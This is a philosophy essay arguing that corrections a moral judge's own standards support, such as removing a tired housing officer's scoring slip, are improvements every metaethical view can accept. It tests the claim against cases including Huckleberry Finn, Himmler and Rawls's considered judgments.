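# Self-endorsed corrections as the common ground of better moral judgment

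## Moral judges, their own standards and four kinds of correction

A moral judgment is a verdict about what someone ought to do, or about what is fair, wrong or owed. Some institutions are considering using AI systems to make such judgments. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts to get right, so it is hard to say what "judging better" means.

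Some changes to a verdict, though, are self-endorsed corrections, meaning that the judge's own standards support them. The judge may be a person or an AI system. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) came close to stating this idea in general form in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They wrote that most people, including many who deny that there are objective moral facts, admit that ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias should not drive a moral judgment. These influences are therefore distortions "even according to people who are subject to them". A related but bolder claim is that self-endorsed corrections are the one part of better moral judgment on which everybody can agree, whatever they believe about moral truth.

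### The housing officer

Suppose the judge is a housing officer who ranks homeless families for her council's handful of emergency flats. There are many more families than flats. She believes only need should count. She scores each file for need from 0 to 20 and reads forty files in a day.

Real offices work in much the same way. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), many housing providers in Los Angeles ask homeless people a standard set of questions and turn the answers into a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Historically, the score set a person's place in the queue, and a score of 8 or more put them in line for permanent housing with support.

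The officer's own standards are the principles, weights and views about relevance that she accepts, whether she states them or shows them in her settled judgments. She states, for example, that only need should count. She may never have said that a sick child counts for more than a cramped kitchen, but years of her rankings show that she thinks so. Her verdicts are now corrected in four ways.

**A slip** is a verdict that departs from the judge's own standards because of a passing state or circumstance. Philosophers who borrow from linguistics call it an error of performance rather than competence. Suppose someone scoring housing applications opens her thirty-seventh file at half past five, when she is tired. The applicants are a couple with a newborn in a damp hostel room, and she gives them 11. The next morning the same file comes back to her and she gives it 15. She read every line both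 times, but tiredness can make people less patient. Since her tiredness has nothing to do with how badly the couple need a flat, she drops the 11 without any argument.

To decide which of the two numbers to drop, she also needs a view about the conditions in which she trusts her own judgment, and most people have one. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* begins with a transplant surgeon woken by a phone call at three in the morning. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. It would be odd for him to claim afterwards that he judged best under those conditions.

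**A missing fact.** The twelfth file describes a family of four staying with a grandmother, and the officer gives it a score of 7. Two days later a colleague tells her that the grandmother's building is unsafe and the family must leave by Friday. She raises the score to 16.

She made no slip here. She was alert and read carefully, and anyone who shared her standards would have given about 7 based on the file. If the file had contained the notice to leave and she had skimmed past it, that inattention would have been a slip, but the notice was not there. She still accepts this change as readily as the one from 11 to 15, because her standard of need calls for both. Self-endorsed corrections therefore include more than performance errors.

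The philosopher Sharon Street argues that a person's own standards can support a conclusion that depends on a fact she does not know. Harvard's *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, lays out the argument. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, and that flying is the only way. If she attends to both thoughts together, she cannot also judge that she has no reason at all to board a plane. Now suppose that flying is the only way but she does not know it. Street holds that she still has a reason to board the plane *by her own lights*, because her aim and the facts together settle the matter, whether or not she is aware of the facts. The handout objects to Street's further step from "by her own lights" to "in fact", because that step needs a substantive moral assumption of its own. A self-endorsed correction does not need that step, because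 we can say that 16 is the officer's verdict by her own lights without saying that 16 is the true measure of anything.

A true fact can also change a verdict without correcting it. Suppose the colleague adds that the father has an old conviction for assault, and the officer finds herself lowering the score to 13. She now has more information, but by her own standards 13 is the worse verdict, because a conviction is not part of need. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg allow for such cases by saying that a better-informed judgment is better, or at least closer to people's real values, if the new information is relevant and *they see it as relevant*.

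They take their model from Justice Thurgood Marshall of the United States Supreme Court, who argued that Americans knew little about the facts that mattered most to the morality of the death penalty, and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. On this reading, Marshall was predicting where the public's own values would lead them, not asking them to adopt his, and his prediction could turn out to be false.

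**An inconsistency.** Three families tie on 14, and the officer breaks the tie by comparing them two at a time. She puts the first above the second because illness seems more pressing than overcrowding, and the second above the third because overcrowding seems worse than a short deadline for moving out. After lunch, she puts the third above the first because the deadline now seems more urgent than the illness. Each choice looks sensible. But if only need counts, each is a claim about which of two families needs the flat more, and she has not noticed that the three claims cannot all be right.

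Statisticians call such a loop a circular triad. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used an old measure based on these triads, the coefficient of consistency, to test how consistently three large language models rank homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment. The coefficient is one minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible, so 1 means no loops and 0 means as many as possible. If the officer compared every pair among her forty files, she would make 780 comparisons covering 9,880 groups of three, of which at most 2,660 could be circular. The loops harm families because someone has to break each one to produce a list, and a family's place then depends, as Pokharel and colleagues point out, on arbitrary features of how the loop was broken.

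Loops within one ranking and changes from one ranking to the next are separate matters. An officer who shuffled the files at random each day and compared every pair by the shuffled order would never produce a loop, but would give a different list every day. An officer with a fixed set of loops could give the same list every time.

The loop violates her standards, but they may not determine which of the three verdicts she should give up. Street suggests that in such conflicts the more deeply held judgment wins, where depth depends on how strongly the person holds it and how close it is to the centre of everything else she values. The Harvard handout objects that preferring the deeper judgment is itself a substantive commitment, which does not follow from the mere idea of valuing something. There may also be no inconsistency to remove. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg allow that the force of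 a moral consideration can vary with its context, and that such variation is hard to distinguish from confusion. If a deadline really does matter more beside an illness than beside overcrowding, the officer's three verdicts may be consistent, though she would then need to give some explanation of why.

A steady prejudice also belongs here. Suppose that for years, fresh or tired, she has given families from one estate two points too few. This pattern conflicts with the principle she states, so she has reason to correct it once she sees it. It is not a slip, because nothing temporary causes it. Counting loops would never reveal it, and Pokharel and colleagues warn that their measures cannot detect a judge who is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

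**A change of standard.** A new manager reads an officer's list and tells her that time in the queue should count too, not just need. Some of the families near the bottom have waited five months, while the family at the top arrived on Monday. The officer fully understands his argument but disagrees with it.

Many others are in the manager's position. *Local authority allocation schemes*, by the housing charity Shelter, explains that English councils that rank applicants by points often award them for waiting time as well as need. The *Housing Act 1996* also lets councils consider an applicant's money, behaviour and local connection, though the relevant part governs the allocation of social housing, not emergency placements. According to Pokharel and colleagues, policies in American homeless services often require workers to put the most vulnerable first, but evaluate those workers on outcomes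 that favour whoever would benefit most. When Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team asked members of the public what should decide who gets a kidney, almost all of them named urgency of need, but they also named time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success.

This shows that the officer's standard is unusual, not that she has made a mistake by that standard. If she gives way, the list will change because the manager's standard has replaced hers, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether the manager's is the better one. This brings back the metaethical disagreement, because people who differ about what moral judgments are will also differ about what "a better standard" could mean.

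The manager could also correct her without changing her standard. If he tells her that the council promised the waiting families a place by spring, and she believes in keeping promises, he has supplied a missing fact. If he shows her that last year she twice moved a family up because it had "been so patient", he has found an inconsistency, and she may decide that waiting mattered to her all along. A correction counts as a change of standard only if nothing she already accepts supports it. This can be hard to judge in practice, because people do not have a full list of what they accept.

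Proposals to use machines to improve moral judgment divide along the same line. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe an AI adviser that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge free of ordinary human failings. Firth's observer is absolutist, but their adviser would work from the principles and values of the person it advises. It could help the officer with the tired score, the unsafe building and the loop. It would have no reason to take the manager's side unless her own principles gave it one.

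### Five views of what a moral judgment is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree that moral claims are meant to report facts and that at least some of them are true. When the officer judges that the family in the unsafe building ought to get the flat, she means to report a fact. Traditional realists add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, so the officer, her manager and the whole council could all be wrong.

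According to the same encyclopedia's *Constructivism in metaethics* (2017), constructivists accept that there may be moral truths but think these depend on what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice. Street's version relies instead on each person's own standpoint. The officer has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has it survives scrutiny in light of her other judgments about what she has reason to do.

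Expressivists hold that moral sentences primarily express attitudes for or against something, rather than report facts. The encyclopedia article *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* credits Allan Gibbard with the most systematic version of this view. For Gibbard, to call an action rational is roughly to express one's acceptance of norms that allow it, and he builds his account of moral judgments on this. Simon Blackburn, in his "quasi-realism," tries to show that people may still treat moral judgments as true or false.

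Under the working definition in the encyclopedia's *Moral Relativism* (2004), relativists hold that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. On this view, "Only need should count" could be true in the officer's town and false in the next one.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments are attempts to state truths, but think they are never true. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares error theorists to atheists, who think that people talking about God mean to state truths but that the world does not contain what would make their statements true. For an error theorist, neither the officer nor her manager is right about who ought to get the flat.

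These five can overlap. Relativism is the opposite of absolutism, the view that moral truth is not relative to anyone, so a relativist could hold that it is an objective fact that different duties bind different groups. Philosophers also dispute whether expressivists are committed to a kind of relativism.

### The shared-core claim

The shared-core claim is the thesis that self-endorsed corrections are the improvements in moral judgment that every metaethical view accepts. It has two parts.

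1. Every view accepts these corrections. Whatever someone believes about moral truth, they can agree that the officer judged better when she replaced the tired 11, took account of the unsafe building and broke the loop.
2. Every view accepts no others. No change that lacks support from the judge's own standards counts as an improvement on all of the views together.

The second part allows a realist to be certain that waiting time matters and that the officer would judge better if she accepted this. The point is only that people with other views of morality need not share that certainty. An error theorist has no reason to share it, and a relativist would first ask whose standards apply.

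The first part can succeed only if "improvement" means something like "a better application of what this judge accepts". It cannot mean "closer to the moral truth", since error theorists think there is no such truth. Critics may reply that defining improvement by the judge's own standards makes agreement trivial.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim less than either part. They write about what "most people" and "many" anti-realists admit, not about what each theory implies, and they do not suggest that agreement stops at the errors on their list. Either part could be false while the other is true. The first is false if holders of even one view have good reason to deny that a self-endorsed correction improves anything. A realist, for instance, might have good reason to prefer that an officer with vicious standards stay tired. The second is false if realists, constructivists, expressivists,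 relativists and error theorists all have reason to welcome even one change of standard that nothing in the judge's own outlook supports.

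## Why realists, constructivists, expressivists and others might all accept these corrections

The housing officer replaced the 11 she gave when tired with a 15, without consulting any theory of what morality is. People who hold such theories disagree about a great deal, but there is a short argument that they should all approve of the change.

1. By the judge's own standards, a certain factor ought not to affect the verdict.
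2. That factor did affect it.
3. Whatever someone believes about moral truth, they have some reason of their own to count the verdict reached without the factor as the better one.
4. So people of every metaethical view can accept the correction.

The argument requires people to agree on the correction, but not on the reasons for it. Similarly, two neighbours can vote for the same bypass, one to get rid of the lorries and the other because he owns a field beside the route.

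Steps 1 and 2 make no metaethical claims, and all the controversial claims about moral truth are in step 3. Step 1 describes what the officer accepts, which anyone can ask her about. Step 2 is a claim about causes, which her manager could check by slipping the same file into her pile on another morning.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg come close to step 1 in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They write that describing influences such as confusion and bias as errors "is not to impose external standards that they reject", where "they" covers "many moral anti-realists" as well as people in general. Their evidence is that people cite confusion or bias when they attack somebody else's moral opinions, even if they forget to look for it in their own. A man who tells his brother "you only think that because you're angry" has conceded that anger can distort a moral judgment, so he can hardly object that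 the standard is foreign when his brother says the same to him.

Some words on their list of distortions make agreement look easier than it is. Everyone is against *excessive* emotion, because "excessive" means too much, but people still disagree about how much is too much. A campaigner against torture may think her anger lets her see what calmer people miss, and if she is settled in that view, calming her down corrects nothing by her standards. Step 1 works best with a neutrally described factor, such as the time of day or the file's place in the pile, so that the judge can say whether it ought to count.

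### Five reasons for one correction

A realist believes that the couple with the newborn have a claim of a certain strength, whatever anyone thinks of it, and that the officer's score is her attempt to measure it. The claim is no weaker at half past five than at nine in the morning, so the realist wants to remove the influence of the time of day, which makes the score less accurate.

Suppose, as the realist does, that there is a true score, and that the officer's standards put her off it by a steady amount, *b*, because she gives something slightly too much or too little weight. Tiredness adds a further error with mean *m* and variance *s*². Her mean squared error is then *b*² when she is rested and (*b* + *m*)² + *s*² when she is tired. If tiredness pushes her scores up as much as down, *m* is zero, and rest reduces her mean squared error by *s*² however large *b* is. In that case the realist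 can expect rest to help without thinking that the officer's standards are right. But if *m* and *b* have opposite signs, tiredness partly cancels the error from her standards, and rest may make her scores less accurate.

For Street's constructivist, the officer's own standpoint determines the only true score there is. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a passage in which Street considers communities that apply their words for "good" to different things, and writes that there is "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" to decide whose sense is better. Only the 15 is consistent with the officer's other judgments and the facts. So on Street's view, correcting the 11 brings the officer closer to the only kind of truth there is about her reasons, and this doesn't require assuming that her standards match something outside her.

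Expressivists explain the improvement through attitudes towards attitudes. Blackburn treats a person's moral outlook as something that responds to beliefs about the facts with approval or disapproval. People also approve and disapprove of outlooks, as when they admire patience or distrust a magistrate who is more lenient after lunch. The officer disapproves of any way of scoring families that varies with how tired the scorer is, and she expresses that disapproval when she calls the 15 better. Andy Egan has argued that this account leaves Blackburn with a problem about errors that no amount of self-improvement would correct, but a score distorted by tiredness is not an error of that kind.

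For a relativist, the 15 is the correct verdict relative to the officer's standards. But most relativists judge moral truth by a group's standards, and hers may differ from her town's. If the town thinks that waiting time matters too, applying "only need should count" more exactly could take her further from what is true relative to the town's standards. Correcting for tiredness rarely causes this problem, since few towns think families should get priority for having their files read before the officer's break.

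An error theorist thinks that neither number is right, but can still notice that the officer wants the flats to go to the neediest families and that using the 11 works against this. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares error theorists with atheists. An atheist can tell a priest that he skipped a verse of the service, and the priest, who wanted to say all of it, has reason to thank him.

### Huckleberry Finn on the river

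The best-known case of someone who does well by failing his own standards comes from Mark Twain, and *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) brought it into philosophy. Huck is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty about Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never harmed him. He feels worse when Jim talks of stealing his own children out of slavery. Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaway slaves stop the canoe and ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds that he can't, and says "He's white." He goes back to the raft ashamed of his weakness.

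Bennett points out that Huck's reasons, about property, gratitude and what Miss Watson deserves, all favor giving Jim up. Against them he has only a sick feeling. Philosophers call what he does inverse akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* defines it as doing the right thing for the right reasons despite a considered judgment that it is wrong.

Suppose someone offers Huck a correction. By his own standards, sympathy kept him from his duty to turn Jim in, and he might have done it after a good night's sleep. The correction would send Jim back into slavery, and it is hard to see why anyone who hates slavery would call it an improvement.

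One can correctly reply that Huck never made a slip, because he thought that he ought to give Jim up before, during and after the conversation with the slave hunters. Only his conduct departed from his judgment, and the shared-core claim is about judgments. But the reply fails if the story changes slightly, so that Huck thinks for a minute in the canoe that protecting Jim is right, and takes it back when he has calmed down. In that version, sympathy moves his moral verdict against his principles.

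A more interesting reply starts from Nomy Arpaly's reading of the novel, which Clarke (2020) sets out and attacks in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*. Arpaly thinks that during the journey Huck has constantly taken in evidence that Jim is a person like himself, without reflecting on it, and that this stops him from turning Jim in when he is in the canoe. Metapsychology's review of her book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, attributes to her the view that acting against one's "best" judgment may be rational as well as moral. If Arpaly is right and Huck's view of Jim has settled, then his standards include something he has never stated that conflicts with the slave-owner's principle. He could remove this inconsistency by dropping the principle, so turning Jim in would not clearly be a self-endorsed correction.

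Clarke doubts that Huck's view of Jim goes so deep. In the last part of the novel, Huck and Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from a locked cabin, but they keep him there for three weeks so that Tom can act out an adventure story. They let rats bite him and hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck seems pleased with how the candlestick worked, and he never doubts that slavery is acceptable. When Jim gives up his chance of escape to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside", which makes Jim an exception and leaves the racist scheme unchanged.

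Clarke suggests that on the river Huck had come to think only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. This explains the lie to the slave hunters as well as Arpaly's account does, so the lie alone cannot settle what Huck's standards were. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) also disputes the label and argues for moral incapacity, meaning that Huck could not bring himself to give Jim up. If Clarke is right, Arpaly's reading cannot rescue the shared-core claim, because Huck's standards did require him to give Jim up.

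### Himmler and Caligula

Bennett's second example leaves much less room for argument about the judge's standards. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told a meeting of SS generals that he was proud of men who had kept their human feelings and gone on killing. His physician reported that he called the murder of the Jews a great burden. He also had nausea and stomach convulsions, which the physician attributed to a division in his mind. Suppose that one morning the nausea is so bad that he judges that a trainload of prisoners should live, and that he withdraws this judgment when he feels better. By his own principles the merciful judgment was a slip, so correcting it means killing everyone on the train.

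For the realist, Himmler's standards are very far from the truth, and his nausea pushes him back towards it. Removing the nausea therefore makes him worse, so a realist who welcomed the officer's correction will be appalled by Himmler's.

Anti-realists can be appalled too. Bennett uses "bad morality" to mean only a morality whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he says he cannot prove his own is better. His disapproval is enough for him to prefer the nauseated Himmler. The example also shows a gap in the expressivist's reason for accepting corrections. The officer expresses *her* disapproval when she throws out the 11, but an onlooker who calls a correction "better" expresses his own attitude, which may differ from the judge's. I can say that Himmler applied his principles more exactly after his nausea passed and still deplore that he did.

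Street imagines a version of the problem in her "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre or dreadful but fully consistent. One of them is an ideally coherent Caligula, who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. Street accepts that he has this reason. A cruel man would become this Caligula if he removed all his slips, learnt every fact he thought relevant, and settled all his inconsistencies in favour of cruelty. These corrections would also make him better at torture, since he would no longer release a prisoner out of drowsiness, or torture one who felt no pain.

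Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think some moral judgments are true from every possible point of view. If they are right, Caligula cannot be fully coherent, and enough self-correction would make him stop. Street thinks it might not. Maclure's *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* defends a version of her view and argues that adding a coherence requirement answers a common fear about theories that tie values to context. But a coherence requirement alone cannot exclude Caligula, because Street's Caligula is already coherent.

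Real people also become more consistent in bad directions. Bennett contrasts two men whose principles could have clashed with their pity. Wilfred Owen entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but what he saw there made him give up the idea that dying for one's country is sweet. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century New England theologian, taught that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rightly feel no pity for them. Giving up a principle and hardening oneself against pity both remove the conflict. Bennett suggests that a morality improves when it changes in ways its owner would later be glad of, but a man who has hardened himself may also be glad that he did.

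But slips do not usually make people kinder than their principles. Bennett himself recommends principles because they help people through times of meanness, depression or anger, when sympathy is weak. The housing officer's bad hour was one of those times. The couple lost four points then, and got them back because she had a principle to correct herself by.

### Someone who gives up "better" altogether

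An error theorist about morality can still talk about aims in a way that an error theorist about *all* norms cannot, because "she ought to do what serves her aims" is also a claim about what someone ought to do. Bart Streumer defends an error theory this wide. On such a view, the 15 is not better than the 11 in any sense that gives anyone a reason to prefer it.

The global error theorist is an exception to step 3. They can agree, as a description, that "only need should count", together with the facts in the file and the officer's usual weights, gives 15, just as someone can agree that a chess move is illegal without thinking that anybody ought to obey the rules of chess. This is not a problem for moral corrections in particular, since a person with this view has no more reason to prefer a corrected sum or map than a corrected moral judgment.

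### Enoch's watch

Other anti-realists still want to call some judgments better than others, and in *Why Idealize?* (2005) David Enoch asked what justifies this. He was challenging theories on which normative facts depend on people's responses, such as their desires or judgments. Because people's actual responses are often foolish, most of these theories rely on the responses people would have if they were, for example, better informed or more coherent.

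In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) summarises the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch's reading, and a good battery helps the reading match the time. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. The challenge is to explain why, if the officer's responses make moral claims true, we should prefer her rested response to her tired one.

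Enoch considers several answers. One is that idealised responses give more plausible results, but he thinks this is not enough, because a theorist could adjust any number of theories until their results looked plausible. Another is that people do trust their judgments more when they are informed and clear-headed. Enoch thinks this is because they are realists at heart, and believe that such conditions help them track something. He allows one exception, for theorists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it.

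Sobel defends subjectivists about well-being, who hold that what is good for a person depends on what she wants. He says that a desire formed in ignorance is in a sense not for the thing as it is. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing how badly they would get on, wants a marriage that is not available. Information matters because it makes her desire more truly a desire for its object, and we can see this without an independent list of what is good for her. Sobel also thinks it unlikely that subjectivists chose idealised desires to get the results they wanted, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

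His other example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clear the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do all this without any opinion about which flavour ought to win.

The argument applies well to the officer's missing fact. Her 7 was a score for a family with a safe roof, and the family at the address in the file did not have one. It applies less well to the 11 she gave when tired, since she had read every line and believed nothing false about the couple. Sobel could say that an accurate understanding includes a sense of what a situation would be like to live in, and that a tired reader may take in the words "damp hostel room" without that sense. That would cover some slips, but probably not all of them. Sobel also limits his reply to well-being, though he thinks it extends to reasons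 for action, and he grants that subjectivism is more contentious outside matters of taste. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Self-endorsed corrections are easier to defend, because the watch example supports them. The officer's settled standards exist apart from any one score she gives, just as the time exists apart from a watch's reading. An anti-realist can therefore want her score corrected for the same reason we want a watch's battery changed, which Enoch calls natural, without believing in any moral facts beyond the officer. Enoch's objection threatens Street's further claim that the correction makes the verdict true, but the argument for corrections does not need that claim. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid the objection differently, by treating the judgments of idealised people only as evidence, without assuming that those judgments make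 anything right or wrong.

Enoch could still ask why the officer's settled standards should outrank her verdict of the moment, since both are hers. He puts a similar question to philosophers who give special authority to a person's deeper desires. In the officer's case, the answer is that she meant the 11 as a score of need, so by her own intention it has to fit her standard of need. This answer is weaker for someone who says "I just feel that this is wrong" without applying any standard she knows of. Her feeling may be a slip, or the first sign of something she has accepted all along.

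### A better procedure and a worse verdict

Defenders of the first part of the shared-core claim can answer the Huck and Himmler cases by saying that the corrections improve the procedure, though not every verdict. A doctor who reads the chart has done better than one who guesses, even when the guess would have cured the patient. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) similarly says of Huck that a victory of sympathy over morality may be good and also a victory of irrationality over reason.

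A score the officer gives when tired may, by luck, be nearer the truth than the one she would have given rested. The realist can accept this and still want her to be rested, because her rested scores will be closer to the truth on average.

Calling Himmler's mercy a lucky exception to a procedure that generally works does not deal with his case, because the more faithfully he applies his principles, the more people he kills. If "procedure" means the whole path from the facts to the verdict, it includes his principles, and a realist will say that it was rotten both before and after the correction. If it means only the step of applying the principles, that step did improve, but only as a more effective means to a bad end.

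People of all five views can accept the claim "He judged better by his own standards" about any self-endorsed correction, provided that the global error theorist may read "better" as "more faithfully". "It is a good thing that he judged that way" is a separate claim. It depends on what the speaker thinks of the standards, and realists and expressivists would both reject it in Himmler's case. The first part of the shared-core claim holds only if it is read as the first claim.

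The claim has practical consequences, even if critics may call it trivial. If the officer's manager shows her that the time of day affected her score, she cannot dismiss him by saying that he has his morality and she has hers, because he is relying on hers. Councils also normally hire housing officers whose standards they find broadly acceptable, and everyone concerned who agrees that the officer's standards are acceptable has a reason to want her mistakes in applying them corrected. But if the council found that she had been ranking families by skin colour, it would have no reason to want her to do so more accurately.

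## Competence and performance: the analogy between moral judgment and language

If we call the housing officer's 11 a slip, we assume that she has fairly stable principles that her scores sometimes don't reflect. Linguists make the same assumption about speakers and their grammar. Moral philosophers have borrowed the idea from linguistics, and some of its problems also arise in ethics.

### What a speaker knows

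A man in a hurry says, "The key to the cabinets are on the table." If someone asks him to repeat it, he will probably say "is". He made the mistake because "cabinets" came between "key" and its verb, but he already knows enough English to correct it himself.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky called speakers' knowledge of their language "competence" and their use of it in actual situations "performance". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with no memory limits, distractions or lapses of attention. Real speech contains false starts, broken rules and changes of plan mid-sentence, and a linguist has to work out from this which rules the speaker has mastered. Asking the speaker helps but can't settle the matter, because people follow many rules they can't state and may be wrong about how they talk.

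Some sentences fail for another reason. In one of Chomsky's examples, a speaker says that "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is his friend. The sentence sounds like nonsense, but a patient reader can work out that the students recognized a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and the man is the speaker's friend. Chomsky counts the sentence as grammatical, because it follows the rules of English, but not as acceptable, because listeners can't easily hold one relative clause in memory while they deal with another inside it. A listener who rejects the sentence has not had a lapse, since he would find it just as hard when well rested.

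Suppose a woman always says "we was waiting", as everyone in her village does. If a teacher trains her to say "we were", he has replaced her grammar with his own, much as the new manager wanted to replace the officer's standard. Unlike the man with the key, who made a mistake by his own rules, the woman made one only by the teacher's rules.

### Rawls and the conditions for a good judgment

John Rawls brought a similar idea into ethics before Chomsky wrote *Aspects*. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) compares ethics to inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. He proposes to find competent moral judges, collect their most reliable judgments, and look for principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same verdicts as the judges in each case.

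Rawls's competent judges are normally intelligent, know the facts, keep an open mind, try to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He does not define them by the principles they hold, because he wants a principle to gain support when competent judges turn out to follow it. That would be circular if following the principle were what made them competent.

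He then sets seven conditions for a "considered" judgment:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and not too hard.
4. The judge has looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
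7. The judge did not reach the verdict by deliberately applying a moral theory.

Not all of these requirements concern distortion. The seventh prevents another circularity, since we can't test a principle on verdicts that somebody reached by applying it. The sixth requires agreement between people, so the housing officer would fail it if other competent officers gave weight to waiting time. Someone who only wants to know what *her* standards are can drop that requirement and ask whether her verdicts are stable.

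The shorter list in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) is closer to what we need. It excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Considered judgments are the ones people make when "the more common excuses and explanations for making a mistake do not obtain". Rawls doesn't mention tiredness, but it is among the most common excuses. He adds that these criteria are similar to the ones we use for considered judgments on any subject. They contain no view about what is just, so people who disagree about justice can use the same list.

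Even considered judgments can be wrong by the judge's own standards. The *Outline* describes people who blame others for traits that they could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When reminded of the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they often keep the rule on reflection and take back the blame. This is a self-endorsed correction, though Rawls doesn't use the term. He hopes we can also find out what misled them in these cases, such as a false belief or "a narrow bias of some kind", but he doesn't insist on it.

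In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls uses "reflective equilibrium" for the end point of adjusting principles and judgments to each other, and he distinguishes two versions. In the first, a person considers only principles that roughly match the judgments she already makes, and smooths out irregularities. Correcting slips belongs to this version. In the second, she considers every plausible conception of justice with all the arguments for it, and may end up with very different views. Rawls thinks moral philosophy is concerned with the second version. He doubts that anyone can reach it, and he leaves open whether the result would depend on where the person started or how her reflection went.

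The same section of Rawls's book compares the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar and cites the opening pages of *Aspects*. Familiar precepts such as "keep your promises" may describe our sense of justice no better than school grammar describes how we talk. Rawls warns that the correct account might need principles very different from those in everyday moral talk, and perhaps "fairly sophisticated mathematics".

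### Universal moral grammar

Others turned Rawls's comparison into a research programme. Gilbert Harman suggested in 1977 that moral rules might resemble the rules of a grammar. In 1999 Susan Dwyer argued that children receive too little instruction to explain how they learn to tell moral rules from conventions. John Mikhail worked out the analogy in detail in his doctoral dissertation of 2000.

Two arguments support the programme. People can judge an unlimited number of new cases, so they can't be looking up stored verdicts and probably apply rules to the parts of an action. Children also acquire these rules quickly and easily, which suggests to the programme's defenders that some of the rules are innate. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, calls the evidence "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty.

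Following Chomsky, Mikhail defines a person's moral competence as her knowledge of morality, meaning the system of rules and concepts in her mind, and her moral performance as her use of this knowledge in particular verdicts. He also separates operative principles, which produce a person's verdicts, from express principles, which she states to explain or justify those verdicts. *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2006) illustrates a similar distinction with a baseball player who runs to where the ball will come down. His brain must be working out where that is, but he probably can't tell you how.

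Two trolley cases show how the theory is meant to work. A runaway train is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track. The side track loops back, so the train will still reach the five unless something stops it.

- In the "loop track" case, a heavy man is standing on the side track. The train will hit him and stop.
- In the "man in front" case, a heavy weight is lying on the side track and will stop the train. A man is standing in front of the weight, and the train will kill him first.

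The bystander throws the same switch in both cases, one man dies, and five people live. (In the better-known comparison the bystander either throws a switch or pushes a man off a footbridge. It produces a much bigger difference in people's verdicts, but those two cases differ in many more ways.)

Mikhail explains verdicts on such cases with two rules from the law. One forbids intentional battery, which roughly means deliberately striking someone who hasn't agreed to it. The other, the principle of double effect, allows an otherwise acceptable act with a bad side effect if the good outweighs the bad, the agent does not use the harm as a means, and no less harmful act would achieve the same result.

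To apply the rules, people must first represent what the bystander is doing and sort its effects into ends, means and side effects. We can mimic this by removing the man and asking whether the plan still works. On the loop track, the plan fails without him because the train goes round and kills the five. The bystander therefore needs the train to hit him, and the act is a battery. When the man is in front of the weight, the plan works without him because the weight stops the train, so his death is a side effect. The act is permissible because five lives outweigh his death and the bystander has no other way to save them.

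The rules predict that more people will approve of throwing the switch in the second case, and in Mikhail's surveys more did. About half of his respondents approved in the loop track case, and roughly six in ten approved when the man was in front of the weight. But the rules don't explain why so many people disagree about each case. Trolley cases also fail the third condition in Rawls's *Outline*, which excludes imaginary cases and prefers ordinary ones, so it is not obvious that these verdicts count as considered judgments.

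### Finding out what the officer's standards are

This method gives "by the judge's own standards" a meaning we can study. We propose principles for the housing officer, work out the score they give each file, and compare those scores with the ones she gives when rested and unhurried. If they match over many files, we have evidence of her standards that doesn't depend on her memory or her opinion of herself. We don't use the scores she gives when tired to choose the principles, so we can say without circularity that the 11 departs from those principles.

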